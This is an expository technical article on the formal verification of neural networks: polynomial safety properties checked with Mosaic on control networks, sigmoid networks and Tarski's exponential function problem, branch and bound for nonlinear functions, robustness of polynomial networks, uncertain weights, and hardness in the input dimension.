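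Their method, VerSAILLE, derives such requirements systematically. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. Engineers prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Such proofs already exist for several systems, including aircraft collision avoidance. An existing tool, ModelPlex, then converts the envelope into a formula about a state and an action. The property to verify is that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state that meets the safety condition (here 2B·p ≥ v² and p > 0).

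The verifier thus examines only a single decision, but the conclusion covers unlimited time. The system starts in a safe state, a permitted action leads to another safe state, and the same argument applies there. However, the property contains polynomials in the inputs and outputs, joined by "and" and "or" in arbitrary ways, and the usual verifiers accept neither polynomials nor such arbitrary combinations.

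### Mosaic

Mosaic, the second method in the paper, extends a complete verifier for linear properties to polynomial ones. It first adds piecewise linear approximations of each polynomial constraint to the property, keeping the original constraint as well. For example, for speeds v between 0 and 100 and B = 100, the condition p ≥ v²/200 certainly holds if p ≥ 12.5 and v ≤ 50, or if p ≥ 50 and v > 50.

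Mosaic then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles. Each tile has linear boundaries and its own list of forbidden output regions, so a linear verifier can process it. Treating every combination of an input region and an output region separately would make the verifier analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For one collision-avoidance network, that approach could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries.

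The approximations create false alarms, and ruling out these false alarms requires exact reasoning. When the linear verifier reports a violation at some input, Mosaic determines the phases of all neurons at that input and the whole region of inputs with the same phases. The network is affine in this region, so Mosaic substitutes the affine function into the original polynomial constraints and uses Z3 to check whether they have a solution there. The only unknowns in this check are the network's inputs. If Z3 finds no solution, Mosaic discards the region and continues with the next.

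The property 4·x1·x2 ≤ N(x)² shows why this step matters. On the region where N(x) = x1 + x2, a counterexample would have to satisfy (x1 − x2)² < 0, which is impossible. The same holds where N(x) = −x1 − x2. These two algebraic checks complete the proof, which splitting into boxes would never do.

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is complete for piecewise linear networks. For M constraints, R ReLUs and d inputs, it needs on the order of 2^(M + R + 2^d) steps in the worst case, while applying cylindrical algebraic decomposition directly to the whole network needs 2^(M + 2^(R + d)). The larger of their two cruise controllers has 256 ReLUs and two inputs, so the innermost power is 4 for Mosaic and 2^258 for the direct approach. Mosaic's worst case is doubly exponential only in the number of inputs, which makes it suitable for controllers with few sensors but impractical for images.

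### Results on cars, aircraft and an airship

On the larger cruise controller, Mosaic needed 87 seconds to find all regions with unsafe decisions, which made up about 3% of the inputs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in those regions. After two rounds, Mosaic proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except at distances below 0.08, where a backup brake could take over. General-purpose solvers, which received the network and the property as one formula, did not solve either problem:

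| Solver | Original network (unsafe) | Retrained network (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Violations found, 87 s | Proved, 124 s |
| Z3 | "Unknown" after 510 s | "Unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "Unknown" after 2,550 s | "Unknown" after 2,269 s |
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | No answer in 12 hours | No answer in 12 hours |
| Mathematica | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Finer approximations did not reliably help. On the original network, Mosaic took 228 seconds without approximation and 87 with the coarsest one, but 300 and 139 with the two finer ones. A finer approximation has more pieces and so produces more queries. Finer approximations were also not always tighter. The second-coarsest led to 5,604 false alarms, compared with 1,889 for the coarsest.

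Another comparison used tools that simulate the network and the car together for a limited time. On 0.009% of the states, a tool called NNV took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for a tenth of a second, and three other tools reached no conclusion. These tools solve a different problem and do not need a safety proof to start from, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of that proof than of the speed of the algorithms.

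The aircraft test used networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs in six layers each. The analysis covered encounters with an intruder in level flight. Mosaic proved two of the eight networks safe, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", in 21 and 17 minutes. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact step, because the approximations alone left false alarms. The other six networks were unsafe. Mosaic found a first violation in each in 2 to 84 minutes and listed all violations in 3.7 to 5.5 hours, as 5,259 to 49,428 regions per network. In one encounter, the network's advisory is to descend when the aircraft is already climbing, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The proofs do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found violations even in the two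 networks that were safe with a level intruder.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. In 4.1 hours, Mosaic found potentially unsafe decisions in large parts of the input space and confirmed concrete violations in 72 regions. Training used random gusts, and the sequences that lead to a crash are so rare among them that neither training nor testing had produced one.

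## Non-linear operations inside the network

The degree of a property describes only the constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The operations inside the network can be non-linear too, and then even a linear property can leave the verifier with constraints that no finite list of linear cases describes. The sigmoid function σ(z) = e^z/(e^z + 1), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, is a common example. Replacing both ReLUs of N with sigmoids gives

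S(x) = σ(x1 + x2) + σ(−x1 − x2).

S outputs 1 for every input, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Suppose a verifier has to prove S(x) ≤ 1.5 on the square [−1, 1]². The argument of each sigmoid runs from −2 to 2, so each sigmoid lies between 0.119 and 0.881, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.76. Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 lowers the bound to 1.38, which proves the property. The same split settled both phases of N and left a linear function, but the sigmoids in S are still curved on each half, so a tighter property needs more splits. S(x) ≤ 1 is also true, but no number of splits proves it, because if x1 + x2 runs from a to b, the interval bound is 1 + σ(b) − σ(a), which is always greater than 1. Bounding the sigmoids with sloping lines reduces the excess but doesn't remove it, since a straight line cannot match a curve exactly.

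The division between network and property is partly a matter of convention. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) attach the property to the network as a final operation and check whether the result is always positive. This makes N(x)² ≤ 4 a linear property of a network that squares the output of N.

Operations inside a network feed into one another, and Wurm points out that products along a chain of nodes build up monomials of high degree, so a network can encode any system of polynomials. By contrast, a single quadratic constraint in the property may not increase the complexity of verification. One example is the property that all inputs a ReLU network maps into a given output region lie within a given Euclidean distance of each other. Wurm proves that verifying this property is coNP-complete, as it is for linear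 properties. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that are too far apart. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the possible pairs form a polytope, and if the distance has a maximum there, it has one at a corner, which has a short description.

### Sigmoids and the exponential function problem

Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but nobody knows whether one can exist for every network with sigmoids. The question leads to an open problem in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. He also asked whether this is still true if the statements may contain the exponential function, which is part of the sigmoid's formula.

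An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks. *Verisig* (2018) shows that a question about such a network can be written as a statement that this algorithm would decide. The equation y = σ(z) becomes (e^z + 1)·y = e^z, and the rest of the network is linear. The same works for tanh, another S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that for any n real numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, at least n of those numbers and their exponentials together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Linear independence means that no combination of the numbers with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. In effect, the conjecture rules out unexpected coincidences between exponentials,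 which matters because computing more digits eventually shows that two numbers differ but never that they are equal.

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof that, if the conjecture holds, a simple set of axioms can prove or disprove every statement. The main axioms are that the exponential function is its own derivative and that every bounded set the language can define has a least upper bound. An algorithm can then list all proofs from these axioms until it reaches a proof of the statement or of its negation. This procedure would be complete but hopeless in practice. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so a positive answer would prove a result in number theory.

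Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a converse. They assume a complete verifier for networks with four activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(z) + 1). From these they construct the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x).

At x = ½ the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to −0.693, or ln ½. The inverse functions can be used because the verifier searches for unknowns, and requiring σ(a) = x forces a to equal σ⁻¹(x). Multiplication can then be expressed with logarithms, since for positive numbers c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. So single-input activation functions and linear constraints are enough to multiply two unknowns. Isac and colleagues also construct the function e^(1/(1 + x²)), and a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie implies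 that deciding statements with this function would solve Tarski's problem.

Exact verification with these four activation functions is therefore decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. The proof that decidability implies a positive answer needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues hoped to remove this requirement. The current proof does not rule out a complete verifier for networks with only sigmoids and tanh, even if the answer to Tarski's problem is no. In 2026, Bollig stated the equivalence for the same four functions and described the decidability question as open.

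Networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids are easier to verify, and Isac and colleagues report that the problem is decidable for them. In S, for example, substituting u = e^(x1 + x2) turns the two sigmoids into u/(u + 1) and 1/(u + 1), and ordinary algebra shows that they add up to 1. A second layer would put such fractions into the exponent of another exponential, so the substitution would no longer help.

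As with the tolerance δ for non-linear properties, allowing a small error makes the problem decidable. Finding the maximum of one output up to an error ε is NP-complete for sigmoid networks, as the search for counterexamples is for ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues prove that every linear property reduces to a threshold on one output of a slightly larger network. For example, to express "y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0", they add the output

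−ReLU(−y1) − ReLU(−y2),

which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The error applies to this final output and not to every neuron.

A chip stores every number with finitely many bits, so a verifier could in principle decide the problem by trying every input. But Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantised ReLU networks, which store numbers with few bits, is PSPACE-hard if the property refers to individual bits.

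### Where to split a curve

Branch and bound also works for smooth functions if the verifier bounds each curve between two straight lines and recomputes them after every split. A ReLU has only one sensible splitting point, 0, but for other functions the verifier has to choose where to split.

Two straight lines can bound e^z for z between 0 and 4. The upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the best lower line touches it at z = 2. The area between the lines is about 82. Splitting the range in the middle reduces the total area to 25, but splitting it at 2.6 reduces it to 19, because the curve bends most at the right-hand end.

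Shi and colleagues use this area as the measure of looseness in GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for general non-linear functions. Before verification starts, GenBaB computes the best splitting point for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table. During the search, it looks up the entry closest to the current range. The table depends on the functions in the model, so the same table can be reused for any number of inputs.

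In some networks, one value feeds several non-linear operations. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, a memory value goes into both a tanh and a multiplication. Splitting the range of this value tightens the bounds on both operations, so GenBaB adds up the areas between their bounds when it chooses the splitting point. The verifier can split either argument of a multiplication. To decide which value to split, GenBaB estimates the improvement from splitting each candidate, using linear bounds it has already computed. This takes much less time than bounding the whole network again.

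GenBaB improves verification most for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the yearly verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

### Products of unknowns in attention

An ordinary layer multiplies unknowns only by constant weights, but attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text or image, multiplies unknowns by each other. The input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. The network uses linear functions to compute a query qi, a key ki and a value vi from each token i. The score of token j for token i is the dot product qi·kj. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive numbers pij that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average Σj pij·vj.

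Self-attention multiplies unknowns by each other twice. It multiplies queries by keys to get the scores, applies the softmax, which uses exponentials and a division, and then multiplies the resulting weights pij by the values to get the output.

Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, each a single number between 0 and 1 that serves as its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is

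(e^(a²)·a + e^(ab)·b) / (e^(a²) + e^(ab)).

This is a weighted average of a and b, so it is never more than 1. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound of 1.46. The scores a² and ab both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and each averaging weight can be as large as σ(1) = 0.731. Interval arithmetic adds the largest possible values of the two terms without using the fact that the weights add up to 1. McCormick's inequalities can bound the products more tightly, and a verifier can then split the tokens, the scores or the averaging weights.

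Lightning self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. The output in the example is then a²·a + ab·b = a³ + ab², a polynomial of degree 3, so the algebra of polynomial networks applies.

### Polynomial networks and the nearest boundary point

A polynomial network has an activation function such as z² or z³, so its outputs are polynomials in its inputs. In a classifier, the inputs for which two classes have equal scores form a curve or surface called the decision boundary. The network is robust at a test point ξ, meaning it gives the same label to all inputs within ε of ξ, if every boundary point is farther than ε from ξ. Robustness can therefore be checked exactly by finding the boundary point nearest to ξ.

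Let B(x) be the difference between the two scores, so that the boundary is the set where B(x) = 0. Where the boundary is smooth, the line from ξ to the nearest boundary point meets it at a right angle. Points with this property are called critical points, and they satisfy

x − ξ + λ·∇B(x) = 0 and B(x) = 0,

where the gradient ∇B(x) is perpendicular to the boundary and λ is an additional unknown. Other points, such as the farthest one, can satisfy these equations too, so an exact solver has to find all the solutions and compare their distances.

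In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) measure difficulty by the number of solutions. The Euclidean distance (ED) degree of a boundary is the number of critical points, real and complex, for a generic test point, meaning any point outside a thin set of exceptions. The definition includes complex solutions because the total is then the same for every generic test point, while the number of real solutions varies.

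For example, let a network with two squaring neurons compute x1² + (2·x2)², and let the label change where this equals 4. The boundary is an ellipse, and the equations for a critical point are

(1 + 2λ)·x1 = ξ1, (1 + 8λ)·x2 = ξ2 and x1² + 4·x2² = 4.

For the test point (1, 0), the second equation requires x2 = 0 or λ = −1/8. If x2 = 0, the critical points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), at distances 1 and 3. If λ = −1/8, then x1 = 4/3 and x2 is about ±0.745, which gives two points at distance 0.816. The network is therefore robust up to a radius of 0.816. A solver that stopped at (2, 0) would incorrectly report a radius of 1.

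For the test point (1.8, 0), λ = −1/8 gives x1 = 2.4 and x2² = −0.44, so these two critical points are complex. Only (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are real, and the radius is 0.2. The ED degree is 4 in both cases. A circular boundary has ED degree 2, because the only critical points are the nearest and farthest points, where the line from the test point through the centre meets the circle.

Alexandr and colleagues derive a formula for networks with one hidden layer and generic weights. If the activation function has degree d, and m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons, the ED degree is

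d·(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)).

For d = 2, the ED degree is 2m, which gives 4 for the ellipse. For d = 3, it is 3·(2^m − 1), which gives 21 for m = 3 and 45 for m = 4. For an image with 784 pixels and a hidden layer of the same width, the ED degree is 1,568 with squares and about 3·10^236 with cubes.

More layers raise the degree of the polynomial. With s hidden layers, each at least as wide as the input, the same formula holds with m equal to the number of inputs and d replaced by d^s. Narrow layers reduce the ED degree. With two inputs and three hidden layers of squaring neurons, it is 64 if every layer has at least two neurons, but 16 if the second and third have only one.

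Special weights can also lower the ED degree. In one example from Alexandr and colleagues, the difference between two scores is u² − v² + 1, where u and v are affine functions of the inputs. The boundary is a hyperbola with an ED degree of 4. In another, the difference is u² − v² = (u − v)(u + v), so the boundary is a pair of lines, each with one critical point. They also trained a small network with a penalty that pushed its boundary towards such a pair of lines, and this reduced the ED degree from 4 to 2.

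They find the critical points by homotopy continuation, which starts from a system of equations with known solutions, gradually changes it into the system to be solved, and follows every solution as it changes. Only the real solutions matter for robustness, but the method has to follow the complex ones too, and most solutions can be complex. For a random network with one input and an infinitely wide hidden layer, the expected number of real critical points is d/√(2d − 1). For d = 50, this is about 5 out of 50.

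For lightning self-attention with random weights, Alexandr and colleagues computed the ED degree numerically and compared it with that of a generic polynomial of degree 3 in the same number of inputs:

| Number of inputs | Generic cubic boundary | Largest value found for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 |

The ED degree depends strongly on how the inputs are divided into tokens. With ten inputs, it was at most 117 for five tokens of two numbers each, but up to 1,155 for two tokens of five numbers each. Low-rank attention matrices also kept the ED degree small, because the boundary then depends on only a few linear combinations of the inputs.

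The ED degree measures the work of one exact method for one notion of distance, so it is not a lower bound for every verifier. A verifier that only has to prove that no boundary point lies within ε of the test point may succeed without finding any critical points.

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) takes this other approach. The networks it verifies have no activation functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by linear functions of the input, so the degree rises by one per layer. To bound a polynomial g from below on a box with li ≤ xi ≤ ui, the verifier adds the term α·Σ(xi − li)(xi − ui). This term is never positive inside the box, so the sum never exceeds g, and a large enough α makes the sum convex. For g = x1·x2 on [−1, 1]², α = ½ is enough, and the sum simplifies to ½(x1 + x2)² − 1, whose minimum of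 −1 is also the exact minimum of g. In general the bound is not exact, so the verifier splits the widest input range and repeats. The difficulty then depends on how strongly the polynomial curves within the box, which determines α, rather than on the number of critical points.

### When the weights are unknown

So far the weights have been constants, but Wurm considers networks whose weights can deviate from their intended values, for example because of a hardware fault. Each weight may take any value in a given interval, and the question is whether some choice of weights and input leads to an unsafe output.

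This problem is ∃R-complete even for networks of identity nodes, because it involves products of unknown weights and unknown values. A single linear program can verify such networks when the weights are constant, so the added difficulty does not come from the activation functions.

Wurm's proof starts from a problem that Mikkel Abrahamsen, Tillmann Miltzow and Nadja Seiferth had shown to be ∃R-complete. Its variables lie in given intervals between ½ and 2, and every constraint has the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. These two forms are surprisingly expressive. Since

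1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x),

reciprocals and sums can produce a square, and squares produce general products through 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y².

To turn such a system into a network, Wurm fixes the only input at 1. Each variable a gets a weight with the same interval and a node va that multiplies the input by this weight, so va equals a. A constraint a + b = c becomes the linear condition va + vb = vc on the outputs. For a constraint a·b = 1, the construction adds a new weight q and two nodes that compute q·va and q·1. The property then requires q·1 to equal vb, which forces q = b, and q·va to equal 1, which forces a·b = 1. All the conditions on the outputs are linear, and the network reaches the unsafe region exactly when the original system has a solution.

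The system a + a = b and a·b = 1 implies 2a² = 1, so its only solution in the permitted range is a = 1/√2 and b = √2. The corresponding network has three uncertain weights and no activation functions, but the only fault that makes it unsafe involves irrational weights, so no verifier can write that fault as a list of fractions.

The problem stays ∃R-complete even when the tolerance intervals shrink as the network grows, in proportion to any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of weights. Wurm also shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether the network is safe for all permitted weights is as hard as showing that a system of polynomial constraints has no real solution. The proof combines all the equations into one condition by adding up their absolute values with pairs of opposed ReLUs, as in N. The network is safe if this sum is always positive.

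The result applies most directly to analogue chips, which store weights as physical quantities that each deviate slightly from their intended values. Verifying such a chip with a mixed-integer linear program would mean adding the weights as variables, but multiplying them by the activations, which are also variables, makes the constraints non-linear. Wurm concludes that no polynomial-size reformulation as a mixed-integer linear program is possible unless ∃R = NP. The remaining options include relaxations for polynomial constraints and branch and bound on the weight intervals, but these lack the guarantees of the linear methods.

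Digital faults can be easier to handle. If a single bit flips in memory, the number of possible altered networks is only the number of bits, so a verifier could check each one separately with constant weights. This takes many runs, but each is an ordinary verification problem. However, radiation or an attacker can flip several bits, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

The proof also relies on using the weight q in two places. Convolutional layers do this routinely, since they apply the same weights to every part of an image. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still ∃R-hard if every weight occurs only once and varies independently, and what the complexity is if only one weight is uncertain. In practice, engineers use redundancy and error-correcting codes to protect the memory that holds the weights, instead of verifying the network against faults.

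## The number of input dimensions

The input dimension d is the number of real numbers that a network takes as input in one run. It is 5 for the ACAS Xu networks, 784 for the handwritten digits and 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour photograph, which has three colour values per pixel. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists high dimensionality among the reasons why verifiers struggle with networks of industrial size. A large d makes a problem hard only when there are also unstable neurons. If every neuron is stable, the network is affine on the whole input region, and a single linear program verifies a linear property, whether there are 5 inputs or 3,072.

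The extent of the input region is separate from its dimension. The cubes [−1, 1]^d and [−0.1, 0.1]^d have the same dimension, but fewer neurons are likely to be unstable on the smaller one. The two quantities also interact. On [−1, 1]^d, the sum x1 + … + xd ranges from −d to d, so each additional input widens the range of a neuron that sums the inputs. If the precondition limits the Euclidean length of the input vector to 1, the sum ranges only from −√d to √d. An input with a single permitted value adds no difficulty, since the verifier can replace it with a constant.

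The effective dimension is the number of directions in the input space to which the output is sensitive. The running example N(x) = |x1 + x2| has two inputs but an effective dimension of 1, because its output stays the same when x1 rises and x2 falls by the same amount. A related paper, *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), confines an attacker's changes to a subspace of the input space and measures how a classifier's vulnerability depends on the dimension of that subspace as a fraction of d.

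### Counting linear regions

The argument of a neuron in the first hidden layer is 0 on a hyperplane, which is a point for d = 1, a line for d = 2 and a plane for d = 3. The neuron is active on one side of the hyperplane and inactive on the other. The n neurons in this layer therefore divide the input space into cells, and each neuron's phase is constant within a cell.

Let R(n, d) be the largest number of cells that n hyperplanes can produce. When the last hyperplane is added, the other n − 1 cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, since it is itself a space of dimension d − 1. Each piece divides one existing cell in two. Hence

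R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). Three lines in the plane, for example, produce at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells. For a fixed d the sum grows like n^d/d!, so the number of cells is O(n^d), meaning at most a constant times n^d. For 50 neurons the values are:

| Input dimension | Largest number of cells |
|---|---|
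| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3·10^10 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1·10^15 |

Once d reaches n, all 2^n combinations of phases can occur, and further inputs add no cells. If d is less than about half of n, most combinations do not occur for any input. Hyperplanes in special positions reduce the number of cells further. The network of three linked copies of N has six neurons and 64 combinations, but each opposed pair of neurons shares a plane, which leaves only the planes x1 = x2, x2 = x3 and x1 = x3. Three planes can cut space into eight cells, but these meet in a common line and produce only six, the six subproblems of the earlier search.

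Deeper layers cut the cells again. Within one cell of the first layer, the arguments of the second layer are affine functions of the input, so its n neurons cut the cell into O(n^d) parts. A network with ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden with at most n neurons each, therefore has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) linear regions. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the limit is 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8·10^38. That is too many to list, but far fewer than the roughly 2·10^90 combinations of phases of the 300 neurons.

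This count leads directly to a verification algorithm, which Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) write out in full in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The algorithm keeps a list of regions, each with the inequalities that bound it and the affine function the network computes there. For each layer, it cuts every region along the new hyperplanes and uses linear programming to discard pieces that are empty or flat. At the end, it solves one linear program for each pair of region and output constraint. The running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

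*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) had already shown that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with its number of neurons. The paper proved the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute several minima of affine functions and output the largest. Any ReLU network can be converted to a lattice network, but verifying it this way can still take exponential time. Some deep networks have exponentially many linear pieces for their size, and a lattice network that computes the same function then needs exponentially many neurons.

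### Why d stays in the exponent

A running time of n^d is polynomial for each fixed d, but it does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable in d. A fixed-parameter algorithm might make it feasible to verify a controller with four sensors and a million neurons.

In 2025, Froese and colleagues posed as an open problem whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. They now answer this for one of the simplest verification questions, whether the output can be positive for some input, which is the search for a counterexample to "the output is at most 0". They prove that this question is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for networks with ℓ layers. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain increasingly hard parameterized problems, and most complexity theorists believe that even W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

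A standard hard problem for W[1] is finding a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. The proof uses a version in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each vertex gets a different number from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 in which no two pairs have the same sum. Setting an input to a vertex's number selects that vertex.

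The network adds up functions with narrow spikes, each built from three ReLUs:

- For each colour, a function of that colour's input has the value 1 at the number of every vertex of the colour and falls to 0 within ⅛ of it.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs has the value 1 at the sum for every edge between the colours and falls to 0 within ¼ of it.

There are M = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions, so the total is at most M. A clique gives an input at which the total is M. Conversely, if the total is greater than M − 1, none of the functions can be 0. Every input then lies within ⅛ of some vertex's number, and the sum of any two inputs lies within ¼ of the sum for some edge. The sums are whole numbers, and different pairs of vertices have different sums, so that edge joins the two selected vertices. Subtracting M − 1 from the output gives a network whose output is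 positive for some input exactly when the graph has the required clique.

Suppose there are red vertices with the numbers 1 and 2, blue vertices with 4 and 8, and one edge, between 2 and 4. Then M = 3. The input (2, 4) reaches this maximum because 2 and 4 are both vertex numbers and their sum, 6, matches the edge. The input (1, 4) gives 2 because no edge has the sum 5. The input (1, 5) sums to 6 but also gives 2, because no blue vertex has the number 5.

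The earlier reduction from 3-SAT used one input for every variable of the formula, so d grew with the problem. Here a single input can select among any number of vertices, so k inputs are enough however large the graph is, and the difficulty moves to the exponent d. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the widely held assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. It implies that finding a clique of size k in a graph with n vertices takes time n^(ck) in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. By the reduction, ETH also implies that no algorithm can decide positivity with an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d, even for one hidden layer.

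With more hidden layers, the inputs can encode which k variables of a Boolean formula are true, and the later layers evaluate the formula's alternating levels of "and" and "or". Each additional level leads to a higher W class. For a fixed d, the exponent must also grow in proportion to the number of layers. If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for d = 1. Under the ETH, enumerating regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The networks in the proof have narrow spikes at chosen positions, and a trained network may have far fewer regions than the limit.

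Verifying a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms is also a problem in geometry. A zonotope is the set of all sums that take one point from each of several line segments. A neuron ReLU(w·x) corresponds to the segment from 0 to w. After rescaling, each neuron is either added to or subtracted from the output. The segments of the added neurons form one zonotope, and those of the subtracted neurons form another. The output can be positive exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second. For N, the first is the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and the second is only the origin. The result therefore also shows that deciding whether one zonotope contains another, a question that arises in robotics and control, is hard in the dimension.

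### A question that is easier in d

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, so the problem is hard in general. But their algorithm runs in time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of input dimensions, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

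They use an earlier result that a layer is not injective exactly when, in some cell, the weight vectors of the active neurons do not span all d dimensions. The input can then move in a direction that doesn't change the output of any active neuron. In the hidden layer of N, for instance, the only active neuron where x1 + x2 > 0 has weight vector (1, 1), so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output.

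The algorithm searches for such a cell by choosing neurons that are active in it, one at a time. At each step it considers the neurons whose weight vectors would add a new direction to those already chosen. If some input in the remaining search area makes all these neurons inactive, the search succeeds. Otherwise their active sides cover the whole search area, and Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, implies that d + 1 of them are enough to cover it. The cell must lie on the active side of at least one of these d + 1 neurons, so the algorithm has at most d + 1 options at each step. Each choice adds a direction, so none are left after d choices.

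For d = 5, this limits the search to about 6^5 = 7,776 branches, however many neurons the layer has. By comparison, n^5 is 10^15 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. This advantage disappears with a second hidden layer, where Froese and colleagues prove that finding a failure of injectivity is W[1]-hard in d. Checking whether a network outputs 0 for every input also gets harder with depth. It takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, for any number of inputs, but is W[1]-hard with two.

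### One bisection per input

The running example extends to any number of inputs as

N_d(x) = ReLU(x1 + … + xd) + ReLU(−x1 − … − xd),

which equals |x1 + … + xd|. On the cube [−1, 1]^d its maximum is d, so the property N_d(x) ≤ 1.5d is true with plenty of room. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, d] and the output an upper bound of 2d, which proves nothing.

As long as both neurons are unstable, the interval bound on the output is the upper end of the sum's range minus its lower end, which equals the total width of the inputs. Each input starts with width 2, and bisecting it at 0 reduces its width to 1. A box with m bisected inputs therefore has a bound of 2d − m, whichever halves it contains. The proof needs a bound of at most 1.5d, so the verifier has to bisect half of the inputs, rounded up, which produces 2^⌈d/2⌉ boxes. That is 8 boxes for d = 5, 1,024 for d = 20 and about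 10^118 for the 784 pixels of a digit.

Choosing better places to split does not remove the exponential growth. Any box on which interval arithmetic proves the property has a total width of at most 1.5d, including boxes on which the neurons are stable. A box of a given total width has the largest volume when its sides are equal, so each of these boxes has volume at most 1.5^d. The whole cube has volume 2^d, so any proof of this kind needs at least (4/3)^d boxes, which means at least 316 for d = 20.

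Splitting a neuron gives two cases for every d. As with N, one of the two neurons outputs 0 in each case, so the bound is d in both. Two cases are enough because the effective dimension is 1 and the neuron's argument is exactly the combination of inputs that matters. A split on x1 alone narrows that combination only slightly. The sloping lines from the first section also give the exact bound d without any split, so the 1,024 boxes at d = 20 result from combining input splits with interval bounds.

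The two-case proof assumes that the verifier uses the split on one neuron to update the range of the other. A verifier that records only that the left-hand neuron is active, and keeps the old range [−d, d] for the right-hand neuron's argument, still has an interval bound of 2d. Updating the ranges of other neurons after a split takes a lot of computation in a network with many layers.

### When verifiers split inputs and when they split neurons

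Splitting inputs is practical for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five. Cutting each input's range into eight parts gives 8^5 = 32,768 boxes, which a graphics processor can bound in large batches. A smaller box also narrows the range of every neuron, so many neurons become stable. For an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, halving each range would give 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers therefore split neurons instead for image classifiers, where a small perturbation may leave only some neurons unstable.

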